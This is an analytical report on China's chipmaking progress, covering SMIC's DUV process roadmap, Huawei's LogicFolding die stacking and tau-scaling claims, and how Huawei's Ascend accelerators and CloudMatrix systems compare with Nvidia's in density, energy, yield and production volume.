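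| | N+3 (measured) | N+4 (projected) | N+5 (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch (nm) | 57 | 54 | 53 |
| Cell height (nm) | 228 | 198 | 170 |
| Density (million transistors per mm²) | 113.4 | 137.8 | 163.6 |
| Similar density to | TSMC 6 nm | TSMC 5 nm | Intel 18A's faster cells |

The projected densities scale N+3's density by the area that each cell takes up:

density = 113.4 × (57 × 228) ÷ (new gate pitch × new cell height)

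They therefore assume that SMIC can keep the rest of its layout equally compact while it shrinks the cells. If designers have to leave extra space for the wires, the real densities will be lower.

For N+4, SMIC could remove one of the five M0 wires that run between a cell's power lines, which would cut the cell's height by about 15%. The remaining four wires would have to make all the connections within the cell. SMIC would also have to halve the gap between the two types of transistor in each cell, as Intel did on its Intel 4 process and TSMC did in its 3 nm family.

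The shorter cells would also require a tighter pitch on M2, about 35 nm instead of 40. That is below the 38 nm limit of double patterning, so M2 would need quadruple patterning. M1 would shrink to 36 nm and also need quadruple patterning, unless SMIC relaxed that layer to 54 nm and gave up much of its wiring flexibility. N+4 could therefore have three quadruple-patterned wiring layers where N+3 has one. Each adds steps and masks, and the cuts that divide the lines into separate wires have less room for overlay error. At a 35 nm pitch, a cut must land less than 9 nm from its intended position.

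N+5 would require SMIC to move the power lines and some transistor contacts to the back of the wafer, which would relieve the crowded wiring at the front and allow M0 to loosen to about 34 nm. The factory would have to thin the wafer until it could reach the transistors from behind, then align the new contacts with structures on the front. SMIC has not shown this in a product. It would gain little from shrinking the gate pitch further, because even manufacturers with EUV have found it impractical to go below 48 nm.

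Ahmad and Wagner consider each step plausible on its own but expect the difficulties to add up, so N+4 would probably take longer than N+3 did. They don't expect N+5 to compete on cost. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, took a similar view in October 2024. Saleem reports in *ASML’s CEO Believes That China Might Be Able To Produce Chips* that Fouquet thought China might make some 5 nm and 3 nm chips with DUV scanners, but only in limited numbers. The projections support his view on 5 nm, but even N+5 would stay well below the 216 million transistors per square millimetre of TSMC's 3 nm process.

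### Tau scaling and LogicFolding

Huawei wants to avoid some of these steps by stacking circuits. Its chip chief, Tingbo He, presented the plan, called "tau scaling", in May 2026. *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?* (He, 2026) explains that the company changed its goal from shrinking transistors to reducing τ (tau), the time a signal takes to travel through a circuit.

In a simple wire, τ is roughly the resistance multiplied by the capacitance, which is the charge needed to change the wire's voltage. Both grow with length, so halving a wire's length cuts its delay to about a quarter. Designers break up long wires with small amplifiers called buffers, but these take up space and use power.

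LogicFolding is Huawei's main method for shortening the wires. Designers split a circuit between two dies and join them face to face, so a signal that once crossed a wide stretch of silicon can go straight up or down instead. The joining method, hybrid bonding, works in three steps:

1. The factory polishes two finished wafers, each with small copper pads set in glass-like oxide, and aligns them face to face.
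2. It presses them together and heats them slowly, so that the two oxide surfaces bond.
3. The heat makes the copper pads expand and fuse, forming millions of electrical connections.

The distance between connections determines how finely designers can split a circuit. Some of today's most advanced stacked logic chips have connections about 10 micrometres apart, or 10,000 per square millimetre. Huawei reached 1.5 micrometres, or about 440,000 per square millimetre. He reports 1 micrometre on test chips for 2027 and expects 0.72 within three years, which would match the pitch of a typical chip's uppermost wires.

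The first product is the Kirin 9050 Pro, which Huawei launched in a foldable phone in September 2026. TechNode (2026) reports Huawei's claim that transistor density rose from 155 to 238 million per square millimetre without a finer process. According to He, folding shortened wires by 20% in typical cores and by up to 70% on some critical paths. In one block, the number of buffers in the clock network, which keeps the circuits in step, fell from 43,600 to 19,000.

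Huawei also reports that, for the same work, the AI unit uses 66% less power than the Kirin 9030 Pro's and the fast processor core 41% less. The power a chip uses for switching follows a standard formula:

power = α × C × V² × f

Here α is the share of the circuit that switches in each cycle, C the capacitance, V the voltage and f the clock frequency. The AI unit's frequency fell by 63%, and its voltage fell from 0.85 to 0.55 volts. Those changes alone would cut power by 84% (0.37 × 0.42 ≈ 0.16). Since power fell by only 66%, α × C must have roughly doubled. Huawei replaced one large and two small AI cores with four large ones, so most of the saving came from spreading the work over more silicon and running it more slowly. Stacking made room for the extra cores, but the shorter wires can't account for most of the saving.

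The processor core is a better test because it can't split its work this way. TechSoda reports that its clock is 9% slower and its voltage fell from 1.1 to 0.9 volts. The formula gives a saving of 39%, close to the 41% that Huawei measured. Lower voltage again accounts for nearly all the gain, but folding probably contributed more here, since a circuit with shorter delays can reach the same speed at a lower voltage.

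Heat is the usual objection to stacked logic, because the lower die has to release its heat through the upper one. In Huawei's own results, the signal processor uses 25% less power but takes up 40% less area, so it gives off about a quarter more heat per square millimetre (0.75 ÷ 0.60 = 1.25). He says a second version, planned for 2027, has corrected this. At full speed, the first version's AI, graphics and processor cores also produce more heat per square millimetre than those of the flat chip.

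### How much logic Huawei has stacked

The first photographs of the dies suggest a more modest design than the name LogicFolding implies. IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026) describes two dies of 120.65 mm² each, one for computing and the other for memory. A commentator who studied the photographs thinks SMIC made the computing die on N+3 and the memory die on N+2. Downing's *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says* (2026) describes the lower die as mostly cache and input/output circuits.

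Bùi notes in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* that the design resembles AMD's 3D V-Cache, which adds a layer of memory to a processor. By contrast, Huawei redesigned its main computing blocks to occupy both layers, according to He, though she also calls the first version conservative and says it folds only selected paths. Huawei may have folded some logic, since a photograph of the two dies can't show how many critical paths cross between them. But the lower die seems to contain much less logic than the phrase "stacked logic" suggests.

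TechInsights' *Huawei’s Strategic Assault on Moore’s Law* dismisses LogicFolding as a new name for advanced packaging. It notes that engineers have considered stacked logic for about five decades, but cost and heat have held it back. The criticism is fair as a history of the idea, but Huawei's fine connection pitch is still a real advance if the company can produce such chips in volume. TechInsights considers China's design software the biggest unknown, because splitting a circuit between layers requires tools that can plan both layers at once.

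Yield could also be a problem. Huawei bonds whole wafers before cutting them into dies, so a good die can end up attached to a faulty one. If 80% of the dies on each wafer work and the faults are independent, only 64% of the stacks will work. Placing tested dies one by one would avoid this loss. He rejects that method as too inaccurate for such fine connections, and an academic cited by TechSoda adds that the equipment for it is under stricter export controls.

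### The claim to match a 1.4 nm process by 2031

Bloomberg's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026) reported that Huawei would start making 1.4 nm chips by 2031, three years after TSMC. Huawei promised only that its best chips will have a transistor density "equivalent to" that of 1.4 nm processes, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *HUAWEI presents the Tau (τ) Scaling Law*.

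Huawei calculates transistor density by dividing the total number of transistors in all layers by the stack's footprint, so stacking two identical dies doubles the reported density. The Kirin 9050 Pro's 238 million transistors per square millimetre are spread over two layers, an average of about 119 million per square millimetre in each layer. That is less than the 155 million Huawei gives for the single-layer Kirin 9030 Pro.

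Even the 155 million is well above the 113.4 million that Ahmad and Wagner calculated for N+3. Stacking can't explain this difference, because the Kirin 9030 Pro has only one layer of logic. Huawei may be including on-chip memory, which the usual formula leaves out.

Ahmad and Wagner recalculated the densities in Huawei's roadmap with the usual formula and got 215 million transistors per square millimetre in 2030 and 295 million in 2031. They think the sudden jump implies either a third layer, some use of EUV, or a much finer DUV process. Reaching the 2031 figure with two layers would require about 148 million per layer, which is between the projected densities of N+4 and N+5. A third layer would lower that to 98 million, which N+3 already exceeds, so Huawei could meet its target without a process close to the 1.4 nm class.

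Other companies can stack dies too. AMD's MI450X, an AI accelerator that stacks a 2 nm-class die on a 3 nm-class one, reaches 460 million by the same method in 2026, over 50% more than Huawei's target for 2031.

Stacking dies increases density, which is useful in a phone, where space is short. But it doesn't fit more transistors on a wafer, as shrinking them does. The two dies of the Kirin 9050 Pro add up to 241 mm² of silicon, 72% more than the Kirin 9030, and SMIC has to print every layer of both, so each chip takes up considerably more of China's scarce advanced factory capacity.

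### How many years behind

Estimates of China's lag range from three to fifteen years, mainly because they compare different things:

| What the estimate compares | Lag | Date of estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's newest phone chip and Apple's | about 3 years | 2026 |
| N+3 and the first equally dense TSMC process | about 5 years | late 2025 |
| Chipmaking with and without EUV | 10 to 15 years | December 2024 and November 2026 |
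| Chinese and Western EUV machines | about 15 years | September 2026 |

The three-year figure comes from the research firm Bernstein, which put the gap at four years for Huawei's previous chip, according to IT之家. Bernstein compared finished chips, so Huawei can narrow the gap with better design or more silicon, even if SMIC's process stays the same.

The five-year figure compares production dates. TSMC began making N6 in volume in 2020, and SMIC's N+3 arrived in late 2025. Bloomberg also puts the gap at about five years. N+2, which reached phones in 2023, came about five years after TSMC's equally dense 7 nm process, so by this measure the lag has not changed since then. TSMC's 5 nm process also dates from 2020, so if SMIC needs two more years to match it with N+4, the lag will grow to seven years.

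In 2023, TSMC's best process was about 2.3 times as dense as SMIC's N+2. In late 2025, TSMC's 2 nm process was also about 2.3 times as dense as SMIC's N+3, using the lower of the two published density estimates for 2 nm.

In *Huawei announces 5nm*, Hutcheson (2025) of TechInsights predicted that Huawei would catch up with the West by 2031. He assumed that each new generation would take Huawei seven quarters and gain it one quarter on its competitors. At that pace, Huawei would complete fewer than four generations by the end of 2031 and gain about a year, so the forecast holds only if Western progress also slows sharply. Hutcheson also wrongly believed that Huawei had already reached 5 nm. Three weeks later, TechInsights found that the laptop chip behind the rumours was made on N+2.

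The longest estimates come from ASML and Zeiss, which makes the mirrors for ASML's EUV scanners. *China is still a decade behind the U.S. in chip technology* (Lim, 2024) reports that Fouquet put China a decade behind the United States in mid-2024. That December, he told the Dutch newspaper NRC that the ban on EUV exports would leave China 10 to 15 years behind the West, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML CEO says China is 10 to 15 years behind in chipmaking*. 快科技's *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远* (2026) reports that he gave the same range in a podcast in November 2026. *Machine EUV* (Rahmoune, 2026) reports that a Zeiss executive also gave a figure of about 15 years, but only for EUV machines.

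Fouquet's range makes more sense as an estimate of how long China would need to develop EUV and bring it into production. It doesn't fit the chips that China sells today, because N+3 is nearly four times as dense as TSMC's 16 nm process, which was about a year old ten years before his latest interview.

Like his predecessor Peter Wennink, Fouquet has a commercial interest in playing down China's progress. In the podcast, he stressed that the DUV scanners ASML sells to China use a platform from 2015 and that ASML has since made eight generations of improvements. He argued that keeping China some generations behind works better than cutting it off, which would push Chinese companies to develop their own machines.

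## Huawei's Ascend and Nvidia's accelerators: what the older process costs an AI chip

Training or running an AI model consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. An AI accelerator therefore contains thousands of copies of one circuit, which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Twice as many copies can do about twice as much arithmetic if the memory delivers the numbers fast enough, so designers often make accelerator dies nearly as large as a scanner can print. Nvidia's largest dies measure about 800 mm², compared with 140 mm² for the Kirin 9030 phone chip. A process's density, energy use and defects matter much more for dies that large.

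The table compares Huawei's Ascend accelerators with Nvidia's. Speed is in TFLOPS, trillions of operations per second. A chip can process 8-bit numbers faster than 16-bit ones, but with less precision. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which data reaches the logic dies from the memory chips beside them.

| Chip | Year | Process | Logic dies | 16-bit speed (TFLOPS) | 8-bit speed (TFLOPS) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Power (W) |
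|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | TSMC 7 nm | 1 of 826 mm² | 312 | – | 2.0 | 400 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | TSMC 5 nm family | 1 of 814 mm² | 989 | 1,979 | 3.35 | 700 |
| Nvidia B300 (Blackwell) | 2025 | TSMC 5 nm family | 2 of about 800 mm² | 2,250 | 4,500 | 8 | 1,100 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2026 | TSMC 3 nm family | 2 of about 800 mm² | 4,000 | 17,500 | 22 | 1,800–2,300 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2025 | 7 nm class | 2 of about 665 mm² | up to 800 | – | 3.2 | – |
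| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 2026 | SMIC N+3 | 2 of about 400 mm² | 547 | 1,034 | 4 | – |
| Huawei Ascend 960DT | early 2027 | SMIC N+3 | – | – | 2,000 | 9.6 | – |

All the speeds are theoretical peaks from the chips' specifications, which real programs don't reach. The die areas and SMIC processes for Huawei's chips come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, and Rubin's power comes from press reports. The 960DT's bandwidth is the roadmap figure in Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*.

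Independent measurements of the 910C's performance are scarce. Lockwood, who keeps public technical notes on supercomputing hardware, cites a report that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek found the 910C to deliver 60% of the H100's performance at inference (running a trained model). The 910C's rated 16-bit speed is 81% of the H100's, and its rated memory bandwidth is 96%. Lockwood says the 910C's dies were made on SMIC's N+2 process, while Epoch AI cites a teardown that found dies from TSMC. Both could be right for different batches.

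### When 3 nm reached AI chips

TSMC began volume production of its 3 nm generation in time for 2023's phones, but Nvidia stayed with the 5 nm family for its Hopper and Blackwell accelerators. Nvidia called its versions 4N and 4NP, so people often describe these as 4 nm chips. Nvidia's first 3 nm accelerator is Rubin, which Epoch AI dates to the second half of 2026. AMD moved to 3 nm for its accelerators a year earlier.

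Until 2025, competing AI chips were made on 7 nm-class processes in China and 5 nm-family processes in Taiwan. TSMC's 5 nm process is about 1.45 times as dense as SMIC's N+2 and 1.2 times as dense as N+3. Nvidia's Rubin uses TSMC's N3P, which holds about 224 million transistors per square millimetre, twice as many as N+3. The process gap between the two companies' newest accelerators therefore widened sharply this year, even though SMIC had just improved its process.

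### Fewer transistors on the largest die

At the nominal densities, a die that fills a scanner's whole field, about 850 mm², holds about 190 billion transistors on N3P and 96 billion on N+3. Nvidia's designers can use the extra transistors for arithmetic circuits, on-chip memory or both.

But transistor density explains little of Huawei's present gap with Blackwell. The B300 is 4.4 times as fast as the 950DT on 8-bit numbers. It has twice as much logic silicon, and that silicon is about 1.2 times as dense, which together account for a factor of 2.4. Huawei's decision to use smaller dies therefore slows the 950DT more than its coarser transistors do. The remaining factor of 1.8 comes from circuit design, clock speed and the power each chip can use.

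The 950DT has 40% less logic silicon than its predecessor, the 910C, and 32% less 16-bit speed, but it supports 8-bit and 4-bit numbers, which suit inference. ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, an interview with the former US official Chris McGuire, treated the modest specifications as a sign that Huawei was stuck at 7 nm. McGuire expected Huawei to match the H100 only at the end of 2027. Huawei has since moved the 960DT forward to the first quarter of 2027, according to *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达* (李, 2026). If the chip arrives on time, it will match the H100's 8-bit speed more than four years after the H100 went on sale.

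The 960DT should double the 950DT's speed on the same N+3 process. Epoch AI concludes that most of Huawei's planned gains must come from larger dies or more dies in each package. Either option puts more silicon in each package, so a failure in assembly wastes more of it. Nvidia is enlarging its packages too, and TSMC plans to offer packages with room for 14 full-size fields in 2028, compared with 5.5 in 2026.

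### More energy per operation

The power formula given earlier for Huawei's stacked phone chip, α × C × V² × f, also explains why older processes waste energy. Dividing by the clock frequency f gives the energy used in each clock cycle:

energy per cycle = α × C × V²

Slowing the clock alone doesn't reduce this energy. A finer process reduces C, the capacitance, because its transistors are smaller and its wires shorter. It also lets the transistors reach a given speed at a lower voltage V. Ahmad and Wagner cite this lower voltage as one reason Apple's and Qualcomm's phone chips are more efficient than Huawei's. Voltage matters most because the formula squares it, so a 10% reduction in voltage saves 19% of the energy.

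Dividing a finished accelerator's rated power by its peak speed gives a rough energy per operation, in picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Huawei has published a power limit for one 950-series product, the Atlas 350 card. According to Lockwood, the card uses less than 600 watts and reaches 425 TFLOPS on 16-bit numbers and 804 TFLOPS on 8-bit numbers.

| Accelerator | Process | Energy per 16-bit operation (pJ) | Energy per 8-bit operation (pJ) |
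|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | TSMC 7 nm | 1.3 | – |
| Huawei Atlas 350 | SMIC N+3 | up to 1.4 | up to 0.75 |
| Nvidia H100 | TSMC 5 nm family | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| Nvidia B300 | TSMC 5 nm family | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| Nvidia Rubin | TSMC 3 nm family | 0.45–0.6 | 0.10–0.13 |

Each figure is one specification divided by another and includes the energy used by the memory and everything else on the card. By this measure, Huawei's 2026 card is close to Nvidia's 2020 chip, which TSMC made on a similar class of process. Huawei's card needs about twice as much energy per operation as the H100 and three times as much as the B300.

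The older process explains only part of this gap. The 30% saving that TSMC advertised for 5 nm over 7 nm would bring Huawei's card from 1.4 to about 1.0 picojoules per 16-bit operation, a little more than halfway to the H100. Design also matters. Nvidia cut the energy of a 16-bit operation by 31% between the H100 and the B300 while staying in the 5 nm family. With Rubin, it mostly improved operations on shorter numbers, so the energy per 16-bit operation barely changed.

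Energy use also limits speed, because a cooling system can remove only so much heat from a given area. The Atlas 350 uses 600 watts over 800 mm² of logic, or 0.75 watts per square millimetre, compared with 0.69 for Nvidia's B300. Because Huawei's chip already has about the same heat density as Nvidia's, Huawei can't easily make up the difference by running its chips at higher power.

### Defects and large dies

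The yield formula applied earlier to the Kirin 9000S has much harsher results for accelerators. If A is the area of a die and D the number of defects per unit of area, then:

yield = exp(−A × D)

The yield formula can be derived by dividing a die of area A into n tiny squares. With an average of D defects per unit area, each square has a chance of A × D ÷ n of containing a defect. The die works only if every square is clean, which has a probability of (1 − A × D ÷ n)ⁿ. This approaches exp(−A × D) as the squares get smaller. Doubling the area squares the yield, so a process that yields 50% for one die yields 25% for a die twice as large.

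| Die | Area (mm²) | Yield at 0.1 defects per cm² | Yield at 0.3 defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone chip | 140 | 87% | 66% |
| Ascend 950 die | 400 | 67% | 30% |
| Ascend 910C die | 665 | 51% | 14% |
| Large Nvidia-size die | 800 | 45% | 9% |

A factory with 0.3 defects per square centimetre could therefore comfortably supply phone chips but still lose more than nine in ten large accelerator dies. SMIC hasn't published its defect density. At the rumoured 0.14 for its N+2 process, 39% of 910C dies would be usable. The formula somewhat underestimates yield for large dies, because real defects tend to cluster on some dies and leave others clean.

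Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably reduced its dies from about 665 to 400 mm² to improve yield. For example, a wafer fits about 65 dies of 800 mm², of which only about 6 would work at 0.3 defects per square centimetre. The same wafer fits about 143 dies of 400 mm², of which about 43 would work. Joined in pairs, these would make 21 accelerators, each with as much silicon as one 800 mm² die.

This gain depends on testing the dies before joining them, since only 9% of untested pairs would work (0.30 × 0.30), no better than with one large die. The joined dies also need circuits and fine wiring to exchange data, and some packages fail during assembly. McGuire used 75% as a generous estimate of Huawei's packaging yield. At that rate, the 21 accelerators would fall to about 16.

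Spare circuits help even more, because an accelerator consists largely of identical cores and the manufacturer can switch off a faulty one and still sell the chip. The H100's die has 144 such units, and Nvidia sells its main version with 132 switched on. Lockwood lists 36 cores for the Ascend 950, spread over its two dies, and Huawei sells versions with 36, 32 or 28 of them.

Suppose the cores take up three-quarters of each 400 mm² die, and a defect anywhere else ruins it. At 0.3 defects per square centimetre, 30% of the dies have no defects. If Huawei also accepts dies with one or two faulty cores, which still have enough working cores for the 32-core version, the usable share rises to 69%. Accepting up to four faulty cores per die, for the 28-core version, raises it to 74%. Although the three-quarters figure is assumed, the calculation shows why a factory with many defects can still produce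 useful numbers of accelerators.

Switching off cores makes a chip slower. Huawei's eight-chip Atlas 650E server is rated at 6.43 PFLOPS for 8-bit calculations (1 PFLOPS is 1,000 TFLOPS), or 804 TFLOPS per chip. That matches the 28-core version and is 22% below the full chip. Manufacturers also switch off working cores to save power or reach a higher clock speed, so SMIC's yield can't be inferred from the choice of version.

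### CloudMatrix 384

Huawei's answer is to join more chips into one system, as it doesn't expect to solve the problem at the level of the chip. Xu (2025), one of the company's chairmen, said in the speech *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* that China would lag in chipmaking processes for a relatively long time and had to build its computing power on the processes it could get.

The first large example is the Atlas 900 A3, better known as CloudMatrix 384 after the cloud service that runs on it. It connects 384 Ascend 910C chips and 192 ordinary processors. It fills 16 racks and uses 6,912 optical modules, which convert electrical signals to light and back, according to Forrester's *Huawei Just Raised The Stakes*. Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 of these systems by September 2026, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode*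 (2026).

Its usual counterpart is Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a single rack of 72 Blackwell chips.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| 16-bit speed (PFLOPS) | 300 | 180 | 1.7 |
| Total memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 1,229 | 576 | 2.1 |
| Network link per chip (TB/s) | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Electricity (kW) | about 560 | about 145 | 3.9 |
| Logic silicon (mm²) | about 511,000 | about 115,000 | 4.4 |

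The speeds are again theoretical peaks. The electricity figures are estimates from SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* and work out to about 1.5 kW per Huawei chip, including its share of the processors, network and other equipment. Huawei's specifications for its next system are similar, with a 100 kW power supply for a cabinet of 64 Ascend 950DT chips, or about 1.6 kW per chip.

CloudMatrix 384 is faster than Nvidia's 72-chip system, but it uses 2.3 times as much electricity for each unit of computing power. Part of the difference comes from the number of chips. Nvidia fits its 72 chips into one rack, where copper cables can connect them. Xu says copper can link two cabinets at most, so Huawei must use optical connections, which need more power and had been less reliable. Huawei's later work on optics gives an idea of how much power these connections use. For its coming system of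 4,096 Ascend 960 chips, the company replaced 48,000 conventional optical modules with 5,500 of a new type. 黄 (2026), in *首个采用NPO的昇腾960超节点来了！华为新款AI芯片将提前推出*, reports a saving of more than 550 kW, or about 134 watts per accelerator.

Huawei's comparisons get more flattering as its systems grow. Xu said that the 8,192-chip Atlas 950 SuperPoD would have 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's NVL144, the original name for the 72-chip Rubin rack, but that compares 160 cabinets with one rack. Peddie, in *Huawei 950 SuperCluster isn’t so super*, compares them by space instead. Huawei's 160 cabinets reach 16,000 PFLOPS on 4-bit numbers, and five Nvidia cabinets reach 18,000. Huawei's 128 computing cabinets have power supplies totalling 12.8 megawatts, while five Rubin racks need roughly one megawatt.

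In both CloudMatrix 384 and Nvidia's rack, every chip can communicate with any other at full speed even when all of them are sending data. According to Epoch AI, Huawei can't maintain this for 8,192 chips. The larger system has 64 chips in each rack, 16 racks in each group and 8 groups, and data travelling between distant chips has to share connections that may be congested. Huawei specifies how much data each chip can send into the network, but hasn't published how much can cross from one half of the system to the other, which would be a better measure of the network's capacity.

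### Whether power and networking can make up for weaker chips

No single chip can hold or train a leading AI model, so thousands of chips have to exchange results, and they sit idle while they wait. The argument for Huawei's approach is that a weaker chip with a better network can therefore do more useful work than its specifications imply. Morgan Stanley analyst Charlie Chan takes this view in The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), writing that the "effective gap is narrowing" through packaging, optical networks and better coordination of hardware and software.

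According to 李, Huawei says its network lets a cluster of 100,000 chips train at 35% of its peak speed instead of 20%, a 1.75-fold improvement. 黄 reports a larger gain of 2.75 times, from a simulation in Huawei's laboratory. Both figures compare Huawei's large systems with clusters of ordinary eight-chip servers, not with Nvidia's racks, so some of the gain only recovers losses that Nvidia's racks also avoid.

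Networking many chips together helps most with models made up of hundreds of sub-networks called experts, a design many large models use. Each piece of text passes through only a few experts. A large system can spread the experts over many chips, so each chip has less to store and read from memory. Forrester notes that CloudMatrix 384 can run 320 experts with one on each die. The messages between experts are small, so Huawei's slower links matter less. Generating text also depends heavily on memory bandwidth, and CloudMatrix 384 has twice the total bandwidth of Nvidia's rack. At Epoch AI's assumed prices of $20,000 for Huawei's 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, the two chips offer equal memory bandwidth per dollar, but the B300 offers 3.4 times as much 4-bit speed per dollar.

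Training models on Ascend chips is harder than running finished ones. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them with Huawei engineers on site, but couldn't complete a run and went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI. The Straits Times reports that leading Chinese laboratories still train largely on Nvidia chips and use Chinese chips more for running finished models. Huawei's software is also much less mature than Nvidia's, so these difficulties don't show how good the network linking its chips is.

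Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 uses 2.3 times as much electricity as Nvidia racks with the same total speed, but electricity is a small part of the total cost. Running the Huawei system for a year takes about 4.9 million kWh, which costs $294,000 at 6 cents per kWh. The Nvidia racks would use $127,000 worth, so Huawei's customer pays an extra $167,000 a year, or 2% of the system's $8.2 million price. The extra cost would disappear if Huawei's customer paid less than half as much per kWh as Nvidia's customers. Several Chinese provinces have subsidised electricity for data centres that use domestic chips.

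DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. At the power supply rating of Huawei's cabinets, they would need up to 250 megawatts, about a quarter of the output of a large power station. Rubin chips with the same total 8-bit speed would need less than 30 megawatts. China's grid can supply even a project this large, so electricity alone is unlikely to stop it.

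In his reply in ChinaTalk, McGuire accepts most of this. When he worked on the question in the US government, he and his colleagues assumed that China could join chips without losing any performance. They thought the limit would be the number of chips and racks China could make, since a system of 15,000 chips offers little advantage if Huawei can build only four such systems.

Huawei's design further strains the limited supply of wafers. CloudMatrix 384 contains 4.4 times as much logic silicon as Nvidia's rack but is only 1.7 times as fast, so it needs about 2.7 times as much silicon per unit of computing power. Making its 768 dies would take about ten wafers if every die worked, and about 25 at a yield of 39%. Cheap electricity can make inefficient chips affordable to run, but the extra wafers have to come from the same few factories that make Huawei's phone processors.

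## How many AI accelerators China's factories can make

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made about 800,000 Ascend accelerators in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026. Other estimates for 2025 go as low as 200,000. Huawei and SMIC don't publish their output, so analysts infer it from the supply of wafers and memory. They also have to decide what counts as Chinese production, because many Ascends contain logic dies from Taiwan and memory from South Korea.

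### From wafers to accelerators

The number of accelerators that a factory's wafers can support follows from a chain of multiplications:

accelerators = wafers × share used for accelerators × dies per wafer × yield × packaging yield ÷ dies per accelerator

The packaging yield is the share of accelerators that still work after assembly. Each accelerator also needs memory, so real output is the number that would work after assembly or the number that the memory supply allows, whichever is lower.

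Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, put SMIC's capacity for chips of the 7 nm class and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They call these figures conservative. For the other inputs, Chris McGuire gave ChinaTalk a generous and a pessimistic set of values in autumn 2025. A wafer holds about 80 dies of the size used in the Ascend 910C, and each 910C needs two. At 45,000 wafers a month, or 540,000 a year, McGuire's values give:

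- Generous (half of the wafers, 30% yield, 75% packaging yield): 540,000 × 0.5 × 80 × 0.30 × 0.75 ÷ 2 = 2.4 million accelerators
- Pessimistic (a quarter of the wafers, 10% yield, 50% packaging yield): 540,000 × 0.25 × 80 × 0.10 × 0.50 ÷ 2 = 270,000 accelerators

Both results are somewhat high for 2025, because SMIC reached 45,000 wafers a month only at the end of the year. The table keeps the packaging yield at 75% and varies the other two inputs. The 39% row uses the yield implied by the rumoured defect density of SMIC's N+2 process.

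| Yield | 10% of wafers | 25% of wafers | 50% of wafers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 160,000 | 405,000 | 810,000 |
| 30% | 490,000 | 1.2 million | 2.4 million |
| 39% | 630,000 | 1.6 million | 3.2 million |

Every published estimate for 2025 fits somewhere in this table, so wafer capacity alone can't show which of them is right.

Huawei's phones are the main competing use for SMIC's wafers. McGuire says the company makes more than 50 million phone processors a year. At 0.3 defects per square centimetre, a wafer yields about 290 working dies of the Kirin 9030's size. The phones would therefore take about 14,000 wafers a month, nearly a third of SMIC's capacity at the end of 2025. Patel and colleagues say that SMIC gives accelerators a fairly small share of its wafers because small phone dies are better business. That could change quickly, since other Chinese phone makers can still order from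 TSMC. They also believe that Huawei gets its server processors and network switches from TSMC through shell companies, which leaves more of SMIC's capacity for Ascends.

Huawei's move to smaller dies also increases output. At the same defect density, SMIC can make nearly four times as many working pairs of dies from each wafer for the Ascend 950 as for the 910C.

Improvements take a long time to reach customers. JP Morgan estimates, according to Tom's Hardware, that SMIC needs about eight months to turn a blank wafer into finished Ascend chips, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC. At that pace, a wafer that SMIC starts in May yields no finished chips until around the following January.

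### The dies that TSMC made

According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of export controls. Epoch AI reports that Huawei bought about $500 million worth of 7 nm wafers in 2024 through another Chinese company, Sophgo. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) blames TSMC for failing to check its customer properly, and estimates that the dies provide as much computing power as about a million Nvidia H100 accelerators. The 910C's specifications support that estimate. Each 910C contains two dies and is rated at 81% of an H100, so 2.9 million dies would make 1.45 million 910Cs, minus those ruined in assembly.

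Because Huawei had these dies from TSMC, its output in 2024 and 2025 is poor evidence of what SMIC can make. Patel and colleagues count 507,000 Ascend accelerators in 2024, most of them single-die 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 two-die 910Cs. These contain 2.0 to 2.2 million dies. If a fifth of the packages failed in assembly, as Epoch AI assumes, Huawei used 2.5 to 2.8 million dies, all of which could have come from TSMC.

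SMIC probably made some of the 910B and 910C dies. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's stock of TSMC dies to last until about mid-2026, which would be impossible if Huawei had used only those. But McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* suggests that SMIC may have made few or none, since Huawei's first designs for 2026 are weaker than the 910C.

Production in 2026 is a better indicator of SMIC's capacity. Epoch AI's estimate for the year includes 1.07 million Ascend 950s, whose dies SMIC makes on its N+3 process. At most 430,000 accelerators, the remaining 910Cs, could still contain TSMC dies.

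### Why the estimates disagree

The lowest estimate came from the US Commerce Department, which said in June 2025 that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year, McGuire reports. Bloomberg's sources put Huawei's 2026 output of 910C chips at about 600,000, roughly double its 2025 output, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*.

| Estimate | Date | 2025 | 2026 | Method |
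|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | June 2025 | 200,000 | – | Not published |
| Bloomberg | Autumn 2025 | about 300,000 | 600,000 (910C only) | People familiar with Huawei's plans |
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 805,000 | about 300,000 with Chinese memory only | Model of die and memory supply |
| McGuire, median case | December 2025 | 400,000 | 1 million | High end of public estimates |
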